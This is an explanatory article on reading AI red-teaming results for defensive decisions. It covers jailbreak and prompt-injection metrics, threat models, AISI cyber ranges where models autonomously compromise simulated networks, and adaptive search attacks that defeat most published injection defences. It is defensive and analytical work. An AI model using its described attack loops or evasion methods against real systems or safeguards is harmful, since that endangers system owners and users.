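# When AI-generated attack results are good enough to guide defensive design

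## What AI attack experiments produce and what defenders use them for

In an attack experiment, a person or program tries to make a system fail in a specified way, and testers record the outcome. Human specialists once did nearly all of the attacking. AI models now also write messages that trick other AI models into misbehaving, and they break into software and simulated computer networks, often without human help. These experiments are a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Defenders use the results to decide what to repair, which protections to build and where to spend money.

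Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. A testing firm uses an AI attacker (a model together with its tools and instructions) to write emails that try to extract refunds the company does not owe. The attacker succeeds in 40% of trials. That figure alone gives the company's engineers little help in deciding what to change. They might buy a filter for incoming mail or have a person approve every refund above £50. They might also reasonably change nothing if the testers gave the attacker inside knowledge that no fraudster could get.

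### AI against AI, and AI against networks

In the refund test, one AI system attacks another through the text that the target reads. Most experiments of this kind use either jailbreaks or prompt injections. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, who wants to get round the restrictions on its output. In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in material that the system reads, such as a web page or a customer's email, and make it act against its user's wishes. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly.) Injection works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of slipping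 commands into a database along with ordinary data.

In the automated version, an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge, often a third model, scores the answer. The attacker then revises its prompt based on the score and repeats the process. This requires only the ability to query the target, and no person has to refine the prompts. If the judge is good enough, testers can also use its scores as a reward to train the attacker.

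The other family of experiments has AI agents attack software and networks. An agent here is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. The simplest tests are single challenges, such as extracting a secret string from a flawed program. In exploit benchmarks, the agent is given software with a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that someone could misuse, and must produce an exploit, a working method of misusing it. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier.

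Challenges like these test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, covers both breaking in through web applications and what an intruder does after getting in. Its software verifies successes from evidence gathered during the run.

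Jailbreak and injection tests usually measure the target, while cyber ranges usually measure the attacker, so defenders should interpret their results differently. A company that owns a refund assistant, for example, tests it to learn how weak it is. No business depends on the simulated network in "The Last Ones", so a successful attack there shows what models can do. Defenders must also ask how closely their own network resembles the simulated one.

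### The parts of an experiment

Every experiment in either family has an attacker, a target system, a goal, a judge and a reported number. The target system includes its defences and settings, so adding a filter to a model creates a new target. In the refund test, the goal might be a £200 payment to a particular account, and the judge might be a short program that checks the payment log.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) formalize these parts for jailbreaks in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A target system L, running with settings φ, receives a prompt P and returns a response R. The experiment starts with a list of base prompts, each stating a harmful request, and the attack changes the wording of the prompt or the settings of the system. The judge J takes the response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The testers use these scores to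 compute an attack success rate, or ASR. Despite its name, an ASR normally gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. An attacker who tries fifty wordings of one request and succeeds only with the last may score a full success on that goal, depending on the rule for counting attempts.

A high ASR is weak evidence of danger when many of the test prompts are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large jailbreak comparison that used 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with between 31% and 52% of them. Some prompts asked for information such as tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade.

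The judge used to score attacks matters as much. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found attack success rates (ASRs) in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. They also showed that switching between two automated judges could change which of two models was rated more vulnerable, even when the outputs were identical.

### The observed rate and the true success probability

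An ASR describes what happened in one set of trials, but the engineers at the refund company want to know how often attacks of that kind would succeed against their assistant in general. This is the true success probability. Nobody observes it directly, and the ASR is an estimate of it.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain the gap between a test result and the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a description of the patients in the trial. Doctors also want to conclude that future patients would survive more often on the new treatment, which is an inference from a sample to a population. Calling the treatment "superior" is an evaluation, because it also depends on side effects and perhaps cost, which survival figures don't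 measure. The same distinctions apply if the two numbers are the success rates of two jailbreaks. One certainly scored higher in the test, but it is an inference to say it would score higher on other requests, and an evaluation to call it the better jailbreak.

In their notation, α is the true success probability: the chance that the attack succeeds, by the true standard of success, on a goal drawn from the whole range of goals that matter. An experiment can only approximate that range with a list of prompts and that standard with a judge.

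Part of the difference between ASR and α is due to chance. If the refund figure came from 4 successes in 10 independent trials, the usual 95% interval for the true probability runs from 12% to 74%. With 40 successes in 100, it runs from 30% to 50%. More trials narrow the interval further, but they don't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If all hundred emails were variations on a single trick, or the judge counted a polite promise to "look into it" as a refund, even ten thousand trials would give a precise but wrong estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with systematic errors like these, which a confidence interval does not reveal.

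The average also doesn't show how successes are distributed across goals. An ASR of 40% could mean that the assistant always gives in on four goals out of ten and never on the other six, or that it gives in 40% of the time on every goal. In the first case, the engineers could probably repair the assistant with a few specific fixes. In the second, the assistant has a general weakness that calls for something like a cap on refunds.

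### Five claims and the decisions they feed

Defenders use attack results to support five kinds of claim, which differ a good deal in what they demand of the experiment.

| Claim | What it needs | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | One verified success | Patch |
| Attacks succeed at a certain rate | Representative goals, a reliable judge, enough trials | Set priorities |
| One system or defence is better than another | Valid rates for both, measured in the same way | Choose a defence |
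| Attackers are improving | Repeated measurements under the same conditions | Set a budget |
| A system is safe | More than any number of failed attacks can supply | Deploy |

**One verified attack proves that a weakness exists**, however rarely the attack succeeds. If one email in a thousand extracts a refund and the payment log confirms it, the system has a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming, as a kind of "existence proof", from their criticism because it doesn't try to measure anything. Over two weeks, AISI staff had several models search a staging copy of its research platform for misconfigurations. AISI found and fixed several real problems without needing to estimate how often the models would succeed elsewhere.

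All of this depends on the verification. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure produces false findings with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the weakness is real by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 0.01. The finding does not show how urgent the repair is.

**Attack success rates** help engineers decide what to fix first, but engineers need rates for the attacks they expect to face, and testers measure them for the attacks they happen to run. Suppose the refund attack works 40% of the time and another attack, which extracts customers' addresses, works 5% of the time. Fixing the address attack first could still be right if the testers spent a week on refunds and an afternoon on addresses, or if real criminals seldom attempt the refund attack.

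**One system or defence is better than another.** Suppose the company installs a filter, repeats the test with 100 new trials, and sees the attack success rate (ASR) fall from 40% to 25%. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large, but the filter might not be the cause. For instance, the attacker might have had ten attempts at each goal in the first test and only one in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues say ASRs should be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR validly measures its own probability. The first condition rules out comparisons like two-year survival on one drug against three-year survival on another.

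Sample size is also a serious obstacle when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that testers need roughly 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate. With AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, their chance is 23%.

**Attackers are improving.** AISI's ranges provide both weak and strong evidence of this. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That gap is weak evidence about which model is the stronger attacker, because two equally able models that each succeed a little under half the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons.

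In December, AISI reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median solution by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because all three models faced the same range and their results differed so sharply, luck is not a plausible explanation.

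It is harder to predict how fast attackers will keep improving. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too. AISI could not tell whether they marked a one-off jump or a new pace. A security budget based on the November estimate was out of date within months.

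The Zero Energy result informed national advice on the day it appeared. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC's recommendations include exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. The evidence fits this type of advice fairly well, because it supports moving faster on measures that were sensible anyway. It can't be used to estimate an individual firm's odds of a break-in, especially since AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test.

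Even when engineers have fixed every weakness they can find and the next round of attacks fails completely, the result does not guarantee that the system is safe. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave this warning after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. It argues that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and that red-team results are "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". A change to the model, its guardrails or the membership of the red team can change the outcome. People nonetheless hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

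Kaur agrees that a clean result does not certify a system as secure but objects to treating it as worthless, because testers can calculate how strong the evidence is. If each independent trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for n = 520 gives p = 0.57%, so a clean run of 520 trials supports the claim that the true rate is probably below about one in 174. This is strong evidence against common failures, since a system with a true rate of 1% would almost never get through 520 trials without a successful attack. But a system with a true rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time, and testers would need about 3,000 trials to push that chance below 5%. For a rate of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000.

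Even this bound holds only for attacks like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result places no limit on failures in deployment unless something links the test inputs to the deployment inputs. Suppose the refund assistant has withstood 520 emails, and fraudsters then send it 10,000 more of exactly the same kind. Up to 57 improper refunds would be consistent with the test. Fraudsters also do not choose their emails at random, and one who finds an email that works can send it again.

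## Whether the assumed attacker and setting are realistic

Suppose one fraudster sends the refund assistant thirty emails copied from an internet forum and gives up when none of them works. Another has read the assistant's instructions in a leaked document and rewrites the email after every refusal until one gets through. Their chances of success against the same assistant are very different, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret until the testers say which attacker it describes and under what circumstances. Security engineers call this description a threat model, and it covers what the attacker wants, knows and can access, what resources they have, and what counts as success.

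### A formal threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaking as M = (s, D, C). The success criteria, s, assign 1 to a response that is truly undesirable given the request and 0 to any other. If the standard is a company's usage policy, for example, s is what an expert on the policy would decide, and the judge is only a substitute for that expert. D is the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. C covers the conditions, such as the attacker's information and resources.

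Together these choices fix the true success probability. For an attacker who gets one try at each goal, it is

α = Pr[s(R; P) = 1],

where P is a random request from D and R is the target's response under the conditions C.

Changing D alone can change α a great deal. Suppose again that attacks aimed at refunds work 40% of the time and attacks aimed at customers' addresses work 5% of the time. If 90% of attackers want refunds and the rest want addresses, α is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5%, or 36.5%. If 90% want addresses and the rest want refunds, α for the same assistant is 8.5%.

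The table applies the definition to a jailbreak test that Chouldechova and colleagues ran on Llama 2, which Meta has published for download, and to "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step cyber range.

| Part of the threat model | Jailbreak test on Llama 2 | Network attack on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria, s | The model complies with a harmful request | The agent takes over the whole network |
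| Goals, D | Harmful requests in general, represented by 100 prompts | Attacks on small, weakly defended company networks, represented by one network |
| Conditions, C | The attacker can't reword the request but can change how random the model's answers are, and can ask 49 times at each setting | The agent starts with access to the network and can use 100 million tokens (word fragments) per run, and no defenders respond |

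The jailbreak test's conditions are realistic for someone who runs Llama 2 on a home computer, but not for a customer of the refund company, who can't control the assistant's settings.

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote their definition for jailbreaks, but it is also useful for networks, where the goals in D include the networks under attack. A list of 100 prompts gives testers 100 examples from D, even if some are poor, while a cyber range gives them only one. Ten runs on "The Last Ones" show how reliably a model can take over that network, but three successes would not mean that the model could take over 30% of small company networks.

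### What the attacker can see and reach

Access to the target is among the most important conditions in C, and researchers usually distinguish three levels of it.

An attacker with full access has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and can use them to calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the chance of a forbidden answer. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known method of this kind, took 500 revision steps per request in one test that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The attacker can do this on private computers, where no provider can limit the number of attempts or close the account. Anyone can have full access to an open-weight model like Llama 2, but only the developer's staff or someone who had stolen the weights would have it for a closed model.

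Some services return the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer. An attacker who sees these probabilities can try many small changes to a prompt and keep the ones that make the wanted answer more likely, even while the model is still refusing.

Most users see only the text of the replies, which is also what an attacker model works from when it revises its prompts after each failure. A fraudster who emails the refund assistant may see even less, perhaps just a polite reply and whether the money arrives. If the testers let their AI attacker read the assistant's internal reasoning after each attempt, they have measured how weak the assistant is against a much better-informed opponent.

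An attacker with more access can do everything that one with less access can do. For the best possible attack at each level, therefore,

α(outputs only) ≤ α(outputs with scores) ≤ α(full access).

An attack that succeeds using only a model's outputs will also work for attackers with more access, whereas one that needs full access may be useless to someone who can only use a chat window. If the best full-access attack fails, attackers with less access will fail too. But testers rarely know that they have found the best attack, and a sophisticated method can fail where a cruder one would have worked.

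Attackers who lack full access to a model can also practise on a different one. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack developed on the target itself "direct" and one developed on another system "transfer". A fraudster could use full access to an open-weight model to write a prompt and then try it on a closed one. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it less than one might expect, and a report of a full-access attack should say whether anyone tried it on other models.

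Attackers also start with different levels of network access. They may be outside with no way in, or have a foothold on one machine, a working employee account or an administrator's rights. The starting point matters a good deal in AISI's ranges.

### Worst-case and typical attackers

Security engineers have traditionally assumed a strong attacker. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later summarized the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

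There are good reasons for this pessimism. Designs leak, and a company can't easily replace a design that thousands of customers already use. The attackers a company sees today also depend partly on its current defences, so if it blocks their favourite method, some will switch to another. And one expert can turn a difficult attack into a tool that unskilled people can run.

Critics reply that defenders pay for protection against attackers who may never come. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users go unharmed each year when so many have weak security. They answer that criminals who attack people in bulk need to make money on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than the accounts would yield. A defender who assumes that attackers will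 always find the weakest point will spend heavily on stopping attacks that aren't profitable. The protections can also inconvenience honest customers, who wait longer if a person has to approve every refund.

This argument depends on the cost of an attempt, which AI is reducing. An attack pays on average if qV > c, where q is the chance of success, V is the value of a success and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose an attack works on one company in a hundred. If each attempt takes $10,000 of skilled labour, the attacker needs to gain more than $1 million from each success. That threshold falls to $16,800 if each attempt costs $168, the median model cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra solution to Zero Energy. A real criminal would have other expenses, such as getting into the network and selling what they stole. Even so, estimates of which attackers will "never come" are unreliable if they were made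 when every attempt needed a skilled person.

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins (2026), the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes security vendors' claim that attackers now move at "machine speed" because of AI and that only AI can stop them. Self-spreading attacks go back to the Morris worm of 1988, and Hutchins argues that familiar defences without AI can prevent even the fastest ones. A company could therefore be right to expect a fast, automated attacker and still buy the wrong product.

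Which attacker to assume depends on the claim the defender wants to support. To show that a weakness exists, testers may as well use the strongest attacker they can find, as long as a real person could obtain the access they grant it. An attack that requires the administrator's password in advance, for example, doesn't reveal much of a weakness.

The critics have the better case on priorities. Expected losses depend on how often each kind of attacker strikes, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. A success rate for the world's best attacker measures only the second of these, and most companies will never face that attacker.

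When a company compares two defences, the choice of attacker can reverse the ranking. Suppose one filter stops 95% of scam emails copied from forums but only 20% of those from a fraudster who adapts to it, while another stops 70% of both. Testing against both kinds of attacker costs more, but if one filter does better in both tests, the company can buy it without deciding which attacker is more realistic.

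Watching strong attackers also gives early warning, because abilities spread. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Records of typical attacks would show the same change only after criminals had begun to use the new models.

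A claim that a system is safe has to hold against the worst-case attack. If the system has withstood only typical attacks, its owner can claim only that it resists what people have tried so far, because attackers can change their methods once they notice that the old ones no longer work.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

Simple hacking challenges are shorter than real intrusions, and their settings are less realistic. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that most of them run on Linux servers in a flat network, where every machine can connect directly to every other, and contain few false leads. Challenges with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find, although Ghanem says that a model's ability to avoid getting caught is probably the first thing to check. Realistic cyber ranges are scarce partly because the people who can build them are busy defending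 real networks.

"The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sections of a corporate network. The agent starts as an intruder who has just gained access, and the attack's 32 steps run from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The newer version that AISI tested in May finished twice as often.

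Attempts were cheap. AISI puts the cost of a run that uses the full 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and at $46 and $1.19 for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro respectively. None of the four models finished the range on its own, but GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older.

The "Cooling Tower" range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned that this doesn't necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 tries, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The April failure was therefore weak evidence for plant owners that their equipment was safe from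 the model.

Both ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and neither penalized models for actions that would set off security alerts. These omissions could matter a lot in a long attack. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps. The intruder would get through all of them only 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a model that finishes the undefended range in 60% of attempts would finish in about 12%. This is only an illustration, since a model that knew about the alarms might act more quietly, and it might not need all 32 steps on another network.

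AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems without human help once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The test was fairly realistic for a small firm with old software and nobody watching the network, but a bank could treat it only as an early warning of attacks it might face later.

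### "Zero Energy"

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy tests whether models can find their own way through a professionally reviewed network. The earlier ranges had a planted route, so a solution was guaranteed to exist, which is not the case in a company's network.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review the security design. The corporate, management and research sections of the network each have a separate system of accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the computers. The models started on an attacker's machine with a connection to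 the network but no account on it. Their goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and AISI gave them no further guidance.

Constantin reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had expected it to last much longer than it did. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the model's median time and cost.

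Some news coverage contrasted these five hours with the five months of human work. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares breaking into a network with building one. No human team attacked Zero Energy for comparison.

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, show a large difference between the models as AISI ran them. But AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so the failures don't prove that the task was beyond it. The Astra models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

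### Which conclusions survive the test conditions

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary subscriber could do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could still look for requests that get through, but a long intrusion would need many of them, and OpenAI also monitors accounts. These refusal rates aren't enough to calculate how often Astra would solve Zero Energy with its safeguards on.

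The model's abilities without safeguards are unaffected. This matters to anyone worried about someone stealing the weights, a dishonest user with special access, or a jailbreak that works reliably. It also matters for planning, because users can often remove the safeguards from open-weight models. If the gap of 4 to 7 months measured by AISI held for GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. That is a rough guide at best, since AISI cautions that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

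Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI investigated alerts or responded to them, so AISI can't say whether the Astra models would have avoided detection, kept their access or caused real damage. The median attack took 15.4 hours, which would give an attentive security team a fair amount of time to intervene.

Zero Energy didn't require the models to evade detection, and a separate test suggests that this omission favoured them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%.

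On the other hand, plenty of real companies don't have an effective security team either. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how the US cybersecurity agency CISA tested two organisations and gained control of central systems at both. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases can't establish how common this is, but defenders shouldn't dismiss Zero Energy merely because their own company employs people to watch for intruders. It would be better to test whether those people notice an attack.

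A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to stand in the way. They still had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the starting position as one of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. So the result can't show that the models would have broken in from outside, and it doesn't test the outer defences they could skip. The models succeeded in all 12 runs, but on an easier network than the one AISI had designed.

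The result still holds for attacks inside the network. Once the models could reach the internal services, they found their own way to administrative control despite the separated accounts and encrypted traffic. This matters to companies because intruders often get their first foothold through a stolen password or a deceived employee. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds, since that model failed on the same range. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version, which should show how much the error helped.

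Other differences between Zero Energy and a real network are harder to weigh. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Both probably made the attack easier. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. The models therefore had less to search through, but also no careless users or neglected computers to exploit.

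AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of the models' capabilities, because a larger budget, a better harness or a skilled human helper could only extend what they achieved on Zero Energy. But the odds of a successful attack on a particular company could be well below the success rate in the test if the company has a security team, current patches or an intact outer defence.

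The same caution applies to the word "hardened". One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" category for cybersecurity is to carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support this rating, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets had stronger protections. A defender needs a list of the protections in each test to know which finding applies.

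### What a threat-model statement must contain

To show why a test should match the expected attacker, CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it might give the testers rope and lockpicks. If it fears a con artist, personnel files would be more useful, and visible lockpicks might give the tester away. If the testers tried to break in and failed, the bank would learn very little about whether its staff could be deceived.

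A company that chooses a red-teaming tool for convenience also accepts the tool's assumptions about who will attack and how, and its testers may not notice. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related tools and concluded that a tool's design contains its own threat model. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, centres on prompt injection and runs a fixed set of tests.

CSET's examples of threat models list the AI system and its privileges, the people involved, the vulnerability, the harm that could follow and a possible defence. Zero Energy shows why a defender also needs to know the attacker's starting position and budget, and what happens when an attack sets off an alarm. A usable statement for the refund test might look like this.

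| What to state | Example for the refund test |
|---|---|
| The target, its defences and its powers | The live assistant with its current mail filter, able to pay up to £500 without approval |
| The goals and where they came from | Twenty kinds of improper refund, in proportion to last year's fraud cases |
| What counts as success | The payment log shows money sent to the tester's account |
| Who the attacker is and where they start | A stranger with an email address and no customer account |
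| What the attacker knows and sees | The assistant's written instructions, and every reply it sends |
| What the attacker can spend | Ten emails per goal and £5 of model use |
| How the defender responds | Nobody reads the alerts or blocks the sender |
| Known differences from real use | The test ran at night, when no staff were handling refunds |

From these details, the engineers can see that the attacker had read the assistant's instructions, which an ordinary fraudster probably hasn't, and that nobody blocked the sender after nine suspicious emails. The first assumption would be about right for a former employee, but it probably inflates the 40% figure for strangers. To check the effect of the second, the engineers could repeat the test with a rule that blocks a sender after three suspicious requests, and see how much of the 40% is left before they pay for a new filter.

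## Whether the attack was tried hard enough

Suppose the refund company buys the filter, and in the next test only 2 of 100 fraudulent emails result in any payment. The filter may be excellent, or the testers may have sent emails they wrote before the filter existed, and a fraudster who noticed the refusals and changed tactics might do much better. Both explanations fit this attack success rate, so the engineers need to know how hard the attacker tried.

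### Static and adaptive attacks

Many published tests use a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. These lists take little effort to use and anyone can rerun them, but they become less informative over time, partly because designers can study them while building a defence. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop behind most adaptive attacks on language models into four steps: propose, score, select and update. Against the refund assistant, an AI attacker might write eight emails, score each from 1 to 10 for how close it came to getting a payment, pick the best ones and base the next eight on them. The scores are important because a record of only success or failure doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which makes the search little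 better than guessing.

The researchers used four families of attack that follow this loop. Gradient-based attacks, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, need full access to the target. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model to make attacks like those that scored well more likely. Search attacks leave the attacker model unchanged and have it rewrite the best earlier attempts. Human attackers do much the same by trial and error.

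The case for adaptive testing comes from earlier work on image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers proposed many defences. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such pictures. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they showed that several other defences had looked strong mainly because they disrupted the calculation that standard attacks relied on, and that these defences failed once attackers adjusted the calculation. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

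Automated attacks on image models needed little compute and soon outperformed anything a person could do by hand. Language models proved harder to attack automatically. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, for example, makes 256,000 queries to produce a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues note that expert humans routinely did better than automated attacks, so they used both.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

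Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter in front of it, and some rely on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work, and they also ran an online contest with over 500 participants. They released the results in October 2025 and published them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

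Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time in a static test but 96% of the time under the search attack. The filter PIGuard did better than most but still let 71% of attacks through. MELON, which uses a hidden check, failed 76% of the time on one model when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design.

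The table gives some of the results for two models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI assistants. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
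| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer who added PromptGuard to that model and reran the static test would see a perfect score, even though the filter made no difference to the search attack.

Some of the defences helped. PIGuard stopped 29% of search attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised the number of queries a typical successful attack needed from 13 to 46. Nasr and colleagues give little credit for this because they were asking whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it takes. In their view, a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips. That standard suits a claim that a system is safe, but it is too strict for a refund company deciding whether a filter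 is worth its price. A fraudster who has to send 46 emails is much easier to notice than one who needs 13.

The researchers warn that their numbers may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each designer's own test procedure. So PIGuard's 71% and MetaSecAlign's 96% don't show which defence is better. Even within the table, where the tasks and the attack are the same, each figure comes from one run of a search whose results vary a lot between runs.

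The search attack and the human contestants both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try each task and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The collective human result is still the more worrying one for a defender. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, and a defender who took that as the limit of what attackers could do would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

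*AutoPI* (2026) cites a separate study that found the same pattern. Adaptive attackers with full access pushed the success rate above 50% against all eight agent defences they tried.

### Attempts that learn from failure

The Nasr study changed several things at once, including the attack method and the number of attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) isolates the effect of extra attempts. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker tries to make an AI defender leak a secret, approve something it shouldn't, or break some other rule. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's response after each one. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

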